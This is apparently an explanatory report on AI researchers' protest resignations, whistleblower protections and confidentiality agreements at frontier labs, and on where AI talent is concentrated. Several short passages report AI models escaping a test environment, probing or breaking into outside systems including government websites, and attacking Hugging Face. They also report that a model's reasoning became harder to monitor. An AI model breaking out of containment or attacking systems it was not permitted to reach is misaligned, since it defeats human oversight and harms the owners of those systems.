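Employees who want lasting limits on their company therefore have a reason to secure them while they are still hard to replace. A petition can win a promise, but the company can later drop it, as Google did with its promise about weapons after the protest had faded. A legal right for independent auditors to inspect a lab's models would not depend on the lab's need for researchers, and neither would a law requiring companies to report serious incidents. If OpenAI's researchers did help persuade it to support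 outside audits, their influence could outlast their bargaining power.

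## Resigning in protest

A researcher who resigns in protest stops contributing to work they think is wrong and takes their skill away from the company. The resignation may also persuade outsiders that the danger is real, because few people give up a good job over something they don't believe.

### Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944. He hated the idea of the weapon but feared that Nazi Germany would build one first, and thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, and he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

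His departure didn't slow work on the bomb. The project employed more than 100,000 people and tested its first weapon less than seven months later. He also didn't warn anyone at the time. American security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons for leaving. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

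Rotblat's influence came from what he did over the next fifty years. He moved into medical physics and helped start the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why others had stayed. Many wanted to see whether the physics worked and put off the moral question until after the test, while some feared for their careers. Rotblat had the advantage of joining for a clear reason that events could remove. Someone who joins a frontier lab to keep less careful rivals from winning seldom sees that reason disappear so clearly, because there is nearly always another rival.

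### Why giving something up makes a warning believable

Economists call an action a costly signal if it persuades people because someone insincere would rarely make the sacrifice it requires. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20 percent chance that a researcher privately believes the lab is endangering the public. The researcher then publishes a worried post, which requires no sacrifice. If half of the researchers with this belief would write such a post, and a quarter of the others would write one for attention, outsiders should raise their estimate to 33 percent.

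Now suppose the researcher resigns and gives up a fortune. If 10 percent of believers would do this but only 0.5 percent of the others, outsiders should raise their estimate to 83 percent.

They learn much less from a researcher who stays. In this example, nine out of ten believers don't resign, so learning that someone has stayed should lower the estimate only from 20 to about 18 percent. A lab therefore can't use low turnover as proof that its staff feel safe.

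Resigning at a personal loss shows that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. The loss is also smaller than it seems if a rival company makes up the lost equity, or if the person wanted to be famous.

### Leaving OpenAI to found Anthropic

The researchers who left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic kept building large models. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, later said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust.

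Several people who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3 left to found Anthropic, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two years later. Their departure was a weak warning to the public, because the founders said little about their reasons at first and outsiders could easily have mistaken the move for an ordinary start-up. Leaving was a financial risk at the time, but it eventually made them billionaires.

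Their main influence came through competition. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within about eight months. Critics outside the industry would have struggled to achieve that. But by 2026 at least one of Anthropic's own researchers thought the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI was itself the danger.

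### The OpenAI departures of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He was prepared to lose equity worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth rather than sign the company's exit agreement, though OpenAI later said it would not cancel former employees' vested shares. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike followed in May. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

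The people OpenAI lost in these departures mostly did safety work, so their leaving may have made its models more dangerous without delaying them. Leike continued his safety work at Anthropic, where it could still help other labs if Anthropic published the results. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which became another company competing to build advanced AI.

OpenAI's board set up a safety committee eleven days after Leike publicly criticised the company. His criticism may have contributed, but OpenAI announced at the same time that it had begun training its next frontier model, which was a separate reason to set one up.

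### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, did capabilities work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years in total at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, "gambling with our lives".

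Coxon thought many people at OpenAI underestimated the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but felt they had to win the race anyway. He was leaving because of that second belief, which is close to the mission argument. He also wrote that executives tried to sound sensible in the press but admitted their fears in private.

Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not accuse either of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such powerful AI. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models. He urged other researchers to reconsider their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Anthropic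 worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*).

Coxon gave up all his Anthropic equity. Staff must work there for six months before any of it vests, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four. If he had stayed two more months, he would have received his first shares shortly before Anthropic's listing, but his warning would have been less convincing. Mills notes that others who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably collected their stock.

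Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, which might have become more valuable if a scandal hurt only Anthropic. This is unlikely to have been his motive, because he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly and a ban on improving models would hurt both companies. According to Stanciuc, Coxon also said he was leaving the industry, which could cost a researcher with his experience more than the lost grant.

Sceptics questioned how much Coxon could have learned in his short time at Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post defending him, mentions critics who put it at only six weeks. Sceptics also pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, so he had planned the publicity. Planning publicity is ordinary for someone who wants to be heard, and it doesn't make the warning false.

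More importantly, Coxon did not claim to have witnessed wrongdoing. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought people sometimes used excessive fear of OpenAI or China to justify pressing ahead. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he thought the race was dangerous, but weak evidence about how carefully Anthropic had behaved.

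### What his colleagues and his chief executive said

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and gave the estimate, mentioned earlier, of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one.

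*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Their support strengthens his testimony because he was new to the company and did not work on safety. It independently confirms what people at Anthropic believe, but it is weaker evidence of the danger itself, since all four may have been persuaded by the same arguments.

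On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuous access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

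Amodei and Coxon still disagreed about the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary. Coxon also objected to private companies making the decision, and under Amodei's plan Anthropic would keep making it until governments or an industry agreement set limits. paddo's conclusion that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing" goes too far, because letting outsiders watch how a company trains its models could expose serious failures. But Anthropic may have planned to let them do so before Coxon resigned.

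### What the resignation caused

Many of the events that quickly followed Coxon's resignation had other causes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing support for a slowdown at the end of July. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd", Axios reported.

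Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He gave a similar explanation in a television interview, calling AI's exponential growth the warning sign (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). A company would also normally need more than four days to agree to a commitment like the one on outside evaluators. Coxon may have affected when the essay appeared or how many people read it. Dated drafts would show whether he affected its content.

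*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened next. Altman matched Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators the day the essay came out. Later that month subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that the slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included independent auditors.

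OpenAI's pause probably had more to do with its own failures. That month it disclosed that its models had broken into or probed outside systems, including American and Australian government websites. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, but according to paddo he had already been drafting it. Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two other AI safety bills.

Coxon's resignation had its clearest effect on what people said. Hubinger's post replied directly to Coxon, and he probably would not have written it that day if Coxon had not resigned. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024. Their messages were much the same and Leike was far more senior, so neither the argument nor the speaker's rank explains the difference.

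Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon found a more receptive audience because most Americans had by then turned against the rapid building of data centres. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of availability cascades, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is weak evidence about whether Coxon was right.

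The companies did not adopt the ban that Coxon had raised. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland, who works on AI forecasting and policy, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

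### Whether cautious people should stay

*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) asks whether Coxon would have done more good by raising his concerns inside Anthropic. Hirschman's warning that an organisation can lose its best critics applies here. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers are especially cautious and 10 of them resign. If only a fifth of their replacements are as cautious, the lab ends up with 12 cautious researchers, who will find it harder to win an argument about delaying a release.

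This argument applies best to safety staff and to people with real authority. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the company loses a cautious voice, but it also loses someone who was making its models more powerful. Coxon was too new to have much authority, so his public warning probably had more influence than internal objections would have. A head of safety who can delay a release gives up much more influence by leaving.

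Staying can also do harm, because it can make a company look safer than it is. Customers, legislators and job candidates can't inspect a training run, so they may judge a lab partly by who is willing to work there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a major funder of AI safety research to a job helping to design Claude's character. Some outsiders will take such a move as a sign that Anthropic is careful, whether or not the new employee means it as one. If they are wrong, they may support weaker regulation than they otherwise would.

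Hubinger has stayed but offers little reassurance, since he tells the public that his employer has no plan for its hardest problem. Even so, his staying may suggest that the situation is tolerable. The less a company listens to a safety researcher, the less their work matters and the more harm their reputation does by reassuring the public.

Labs could measure what they lose when cautious people leave. Some safety staff leave for reasons unrelated to protest, such as illness or a refused visa. If safety tests then become shorter, or more warnings are overridden, than on similar teams that lost nobody, the people who left were making a difference. Comparing these cases with protest resignations would help separate the effect of losing a person's work from the effect of their public criticism.

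An experiment could measure how much credibility employees lend a lab by staying. Researchers could show legislative aides and job candidates the same description of a lab, but tell half of them that a respected safety researcher works there and the other half that the researcher has just resigned in protest. If the second group trusted the lab much less or wanted much stricter rules, that would suggest that staying lends the lab a good deal of credibility. If the two groups' answers barely differed, and labs that lost safety staff clearly became less careful, most cautious employees would do more good by staying.

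## Confidentiality, dismissal and whistleblower law

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he could say publicly that he thought the AI race was dangerous, but he would have risked a lawsuit if he had published the company's code. Frontier labs normally have new employees sign a confidentiality agreement, in which they promise not to reveal information such as model designs, research results, security measures and launch plans. It usually still applies after they leave.

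A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Employers usually ask for one when somebody leaves, often in return for severance pay.

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns that a manager skipped a test of whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, to avoid delaying the launch. The lab promised in its published safety policy to run this test before every release. The engineer can complain publicly that AI companies are careless, but can't warn anyone about this model without revealing confidential information.

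### Why ordinary whistleblower law helps little

Whistleblower laws bar employers from punishing people who report wrongdoing, but most apply only to reports of illegal conduct. Federal law also protects American government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that no general federal law gives private-sector workers the same protection.

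Congress has protected whistleblowers industry by industry, often after a disaster. A nuclear engineer who reports a skipped safety inspection can rely on a law written for the nuclear industry. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to protections for people who report fraud at listed companies, and the 2008 financial crisis led to more. Congress has not passed a law of this kind for the AI industry.

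The dangers that most worry AI researchers often break no law. No American law forbids a company to train a model that might escape its control. A model broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that this might happen and warned a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee.

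### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that barred them from revealing that it existed. People who refused could lose their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. On 17 May the news site Vox reported on the agreements. Sam Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to vested equity, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and had released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

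Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat of losing it probably kept people quiet. The law did little to help. Publicity ended the practice, and that depended on people being willing to talk to a reporter while their equity was still at risk.

In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. The same month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to do so.

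### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Don't ban criticism about risks, or take away vested equity because of it.
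2. Set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let staff raise them in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide whether the other channels had failed. The engineer might report the skipped test, hear nothing for a month and go to a newspaper, unaware that the lab was running the test. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous channel exists, people should use it first.

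Later that year, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. Such a policy helps only if staff know about it and managers act on what they hear. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly overruled them, saying testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

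### The January 2026 dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the decision was unrelated to those objections. The executive denies the allegation.

The timing fits either account. An employer could use a discrimination complaint as an excuse to dismiss someone who objected to a product, but that person may also have discriminated against a colleague. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know when the complaint arrived, who investigated it, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against people who had not opposed a launch. Sayidali and colleagues argue that retaliation is almost impossible to prove in such a case, and that other employees will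 notice. Koch leads AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, so he is not neutral, but the point about proof holds whichever side is right.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of the dismissals. In early September The Information had published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit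 Redwood Research.

OpenAI said the three employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). It alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

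The researchers deny leaking to The Information and say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports their individual accounts:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
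- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The researchers' joint letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

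Some of this would be easy to check. OpenAI's records should show whether Wang asked to lose access to the email account, and METR knows what Korbak sent it. The Signal chats are harder to interpret. People who leak secrets use disappearing messages, but so do many people who want privacy, so the deleted messages don't establish whether the researchers did anything wrong.

The three had been outspoken before their dismissal. On 10 September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated these posts, which supports its claim that it did not dismiss the three for public criticism. It may still have objected to how closely they worked with outsiders.

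In their letter, published on 8 October, the researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its commitment to safety. The researchers also wrote that current staff are afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because colleagues who don't know the grounds can't tell which conversations are safe.

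Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted a reply by 13 November, but none appears to be public. OpenAI has not released its evidence either, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the leak was a harmless brainstorming document shared with three outside researchers. In both cases, the company and the employee disagreed about what counted as sensitive, and the company had the power to decide.

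### What the law protects

How safely the engineer can report the skipped test depends on where they work and what their job is. All the rules in the table are in force except the federal bill, which is a proposal.

| Law | Who can use it | What they must have good reason to believe | Whom they can tell outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | The company broke a law or regulation | Government bodies |
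| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for handling the most serious risks | The company broke SB 53, or its work could cause a catastrophe | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI workers | There is a substantial and specific danger, or the company broke federal law | Federal officials and Congress |
| European Union rules | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | The company broke the EU's AI Act | Regulators, and in some cases the public |
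| British law | Employees and many other workers | The company broke a legal duty or endangered someone's health or safety | Regulators, and in some cases the public |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the hypothetical case, the company had committed to the test in its framework, so skipping it broke the law. The engineer can report that violation without proving that the model is dangerous.

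If the test had appeared only in an internal plan, the engineer would need reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Reasonable cause is hard to show when the test that might have revealed the danger was never run.

SB 53 also protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The person who should have run the weapons test qualifies, but an engineer who maintains training software and heard about it secondhand probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

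SB 53 made it a legal duty to follow a published framework, and California's general law lets any employee report legal violations to the government. The engineer who heard about the skipped test over lunch is therefore probably protected, so "illusion" is too strong for this example. That engineer would have much less protection if the lab's conduct were dangerous but legal.

Neither Californian law would clearly have helped the people OpenAI dismissed in 2026, even if their own accounts are accurate. METR and Greenblatt are not government bodies. The January executive's concerns about children using an adult product were serious, but they probably didn't involve a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it.

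SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and usually tell their directors about reports every quarter. This lets the engineer bypass the manager who skipped the test. But if only five people know about the skipped test, an anonymous report still leaves the manager with only five people to suspect.

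*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

New York's whistleblower law is unusual because it protects private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)).

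Federal law can also protect employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that it ran a test before every release and then skipped it, an employee who reported this might be protected because Anthropic is listed. An OpenAI employee would have a weaker claim until OpenAI lists. The protection depends on what the company told investors, so it would not cover an employee who reported a danger that the company had never mentioned or had described honestly.

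Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect whistleblowers who report internally or to the government, and would stop companies from forcing their disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The amendment also covers contractors. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section.

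Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal because it would not require an employee to show that anyone had broken a law or that more than 50 people might be hurt. The bill had not become law when they wrote in August 2026. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The bill would help the engineer most if early results had already suggested that the model could provide too much information about weapons. Without such results, the lab could argue that a missing test is not a "specific" danger. Congress could fix this with a simple addition protecting anyone who reports that a company broke its own written safety commitments, published or not.

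**Europe.** The European Union's whistleblower directive bars employers from retaliating against people who report breaches of many EU laws. Since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. An engineer in a lab's Dublin office could therefore report that the skipped test left the evaluation incomplete. The EU's AI Office also accepts anonymous reports.

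The directive also protects some public warnings. The engineer could go to the press if regulators failed to act in time, or if the engineer had good reason to believe that the public faced imminent or obvious danger. If the employer later dismissed the engineer, it would have to prove that the dismissal had another cause. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same report but probably couldn't use European law to get a job in California back.

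Britain, which has left the EU, has its own whistleblower law. It protects reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the conduct is legal, and voids any contract term that would prevent a protected report. Staff at DeepMind's London headquarters may therefore have broader protection than colleagues doing the same work in California.

### The case for secrecy

Labs have good reasons to control information. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could run it without safeguards. A detailed report on the weapons test might teach someone how to make a weapon. The threat of theft is real. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, allegedly to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference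 room* (2026)).

A well-meaning employee can do harm by sharing too much. A safety researcher might explain a training method to a trusted friend at another organisation without realising that it would help a competitor catch up. Employees can also be wrong about the danger. An engineer who publicly accuses a lab of skipping a test may not know that another team ran an equivalent one, in which case the accusation would damage the lab unfairly.

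These arguments justify protecting some kinds of information much more than others. Keeping model weights and weapons recipes secret protects the public, while keeping a new training method secret mainly protects the company's investment, although it may also slow down less careful rivals. Concealing that a manager skipped a test mainly protects the manager, since a thief could not use that information. A confidentiality agreement that treats all of these alike is broader than the security argument justifies. Non-disparagement agreements are even harder to justify this way, since they forbid criticism that reveals no confidential information.

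### Ways to meet both needs

A confidential report to the government can let officials investigate a danger without making a company's secrets public. Federal law already protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend this protection to reports of serious dangers that break no law. Officials would need secure systems for receiving these reports and enough expertise to understand them. Otherwise, engineers would take a large personal risk to send reports that nobody could assess.

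Before reporting anything, the engineer might want to know whether the skipped test matters. AIWI runs a service that helps insiders question independent experts without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask how often a model with certain general abilities proves dangerous when tested, and leave out the lab's name. Such advice could prevent false alarms and encourage real warnings, though some problems can't be explained without details that would identify the company.

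Another proposal is to pay whistleblowers. The SEC awards them 10 to 30 percent of the money collected when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The same percentages would do little under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The largest award for one violation would be $300,000, and an engineer with $6 million of unvested equity could lose twenty times that. Protecting the equity would probably matter more. If a lab dismisses someone soon after they report a safety concern, a law could require it to let their shares keep vesting until a court or an arbitrator has decided the case.

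Outside auditors could reduce the need for whistleblowers. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a proposal to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. An auditor who compared the lab's framework with its test records could find the missing test without the engineer having to accuse anyone. Because the auditor would work under confidentiality rules, the lab would not have to publish the results.

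Auditors still depend on staff to tell them which records to check and what those records leave out. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for how he talked to METR, other employees have a reason to tell auditors as little as possible. If he broke a reasonable rule, the company could have avoided much of the dispute by writing down beforehand what he could share. A lab could give auditors and staff the same written list of what staff may share, let auditors interview anyone without a manager present, and promise not to punish honest answers. The California bill could make that promise enforceable by adding auditors to the few people SB 53 lets staff report to.

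Dismissals need a similar check, because a company can't always publish its evidence against a former employee without exposing secrets or private messages. An independent reviewer could read the evidence in confidence and publish only a conclusion. OpenAI could still arrange such a review for the three researchers, if they agreed. A finding in the company's favour would reassure staff who are now afraid to talk to evaluators, and a finding against it would give the researchers grounds to ask for their jobs back.

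## How concentrated AI talent is, and why

A researcher who leaves OpenAI can find a comparable job at only a handful of companies because of talent concentration, the gathering of most people with a rare skill at a few employers or in a few places. AI talent is concentrated in industry rather than universities, in a few companies, and in a few places, above all the San Francisco Bay Area. One kind of concentration can change without the others. If half of Google's AI researchers left to found start-ups in San Francisco, more companies would share the talent, but it would still be concentrated in industry and the Bay Area.

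### Why frequent moves don't spread talent out

A small group of companies can keep most frontier researchers even if those researchers change jobs often, because moves within the group don't change its share. Suppose five labs employ 4,000 of the 5,000 people who can build a frontier model, and a quarter of those 4,000 switch to another of the five each year. That makes 1,000 moves a year, and the five labs still employ 80 percent of the experts.

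According to Zeki Data, 60 percent of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Fletcher and Khan call the industry an "insular development ecosystem". Founding a start-up spreads talent, but sometimes only temporarily. Noam Shazeer returned to Google after about three years at Character.AI, and Lilian Weng went back to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab.

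### Industry and universities

The first jobs of new AI PhDs are the usual evidence that companies are drawing talent away from universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual data report from Stanford University's AI institute, uses a survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. In 2024, 65 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry, down from 77 percent in 2022 but up from about half in 2010. Industry's share fell after 2022 because universities hired more of them (145 in 2024, up from 79 in 2022), while the number companies hired barely changed (288, up from 280).

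Stanford HAI thinks these numbers cast doubt on the idea of a brain drain from universities. However, the numbers cover only first jobs, so a graduate who spends two years as a postdoctoral researcher and then joins Anthropic still counts as an academic. They also leave out professors who move to companies and recruits without doctorates, who make up about half of Anthropic's technical staff. The "industry" category also includes banks and carmakers.

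Of 95 notable AI models released in 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one, Stanford HAI reports. Epoch AI chose the models by hand, based on technical advances, historical importance or many citations. But universities wrote 68 percent of AI papers in 2024, while companies wrote only 11.5 percent. Training a frontier model takes much more compute than a professor needs to write a good paper.

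Companies also publish less of what they know. Without university co-authors, they wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. They were hiring fastest over the same period, so counts of highly cited papers are a poor measure of their talent. These counts miss staff who no longer publish, including most of the people who design a frontier lab's training runs.

Many papers also don't come solely from academia or industry. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) compared papers and code from four areas of AI research. Purely academic teams still produced most of the work, but mixed teams of academics and company researchers were more successful and tended to choose topics similar to those companies choose. Such data can also list someone who works part-time for Meta as a professor.

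### A few companies

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* is the most detailed study of how concentrated AI talent is among companies. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched job titles and descriptions for 213 AI-related terms, then counted moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 10 percent of companies that hired the most people took 55.8 percent of those leaving AI jobs in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022.

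That is a large rise, but the top tenth hired about 83 percent of other workers throughout the period. Big companies hire more of almost every kind of worker. AI hiring was moving toward the same level of concentration as other hiring but was still less concentrated.

Li's team also tested whether companies that have already hired many AI workers find it easier to hire more. In their model, a company that has made *k* hires attracts new ones in proportion to *k*^α. If α is 1, a company with twice as many past hires gets twice as many new ones. In the United States, α was 1.046 for AI workers and 0.965 for others, so doubling past hires multiplied new hires by about 2.06 for AI workers and 1.95 for others.

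The set of leading companies also kept changing. Li and colleagues scored companies by how many people they attracted, giving more weight to recruits from other high-scoring companies. In an average year, 73 percent of American companies in the top tenth for AI workers were still there a year later, compared with 91 percent of those in the top tenth for other workers. A small group can therefore take a growing share of the talent even as its members change.

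These results describe the frontier labs poorly. The study leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private companies, and its data end in 2022, before the bidding war. It also misses anyone who joined from a university or from a job with no AI terms in its description. Its definition of AI work is so broad that Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American employers. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used a similar keyword method on data from the same provider and counted about 1.2 million AI workers in the United States, roughly 80 times the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

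Counting notable models is a closer measure of concentration at the frontier. In 2025, OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44 percent of the total. But this count depends heavily on how often a company releases models. Anthropic released only seven, though few people in the industry would rank its researchers below Alibaba's. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what share of the people who can build a frontier model work at each lab.

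### A few places

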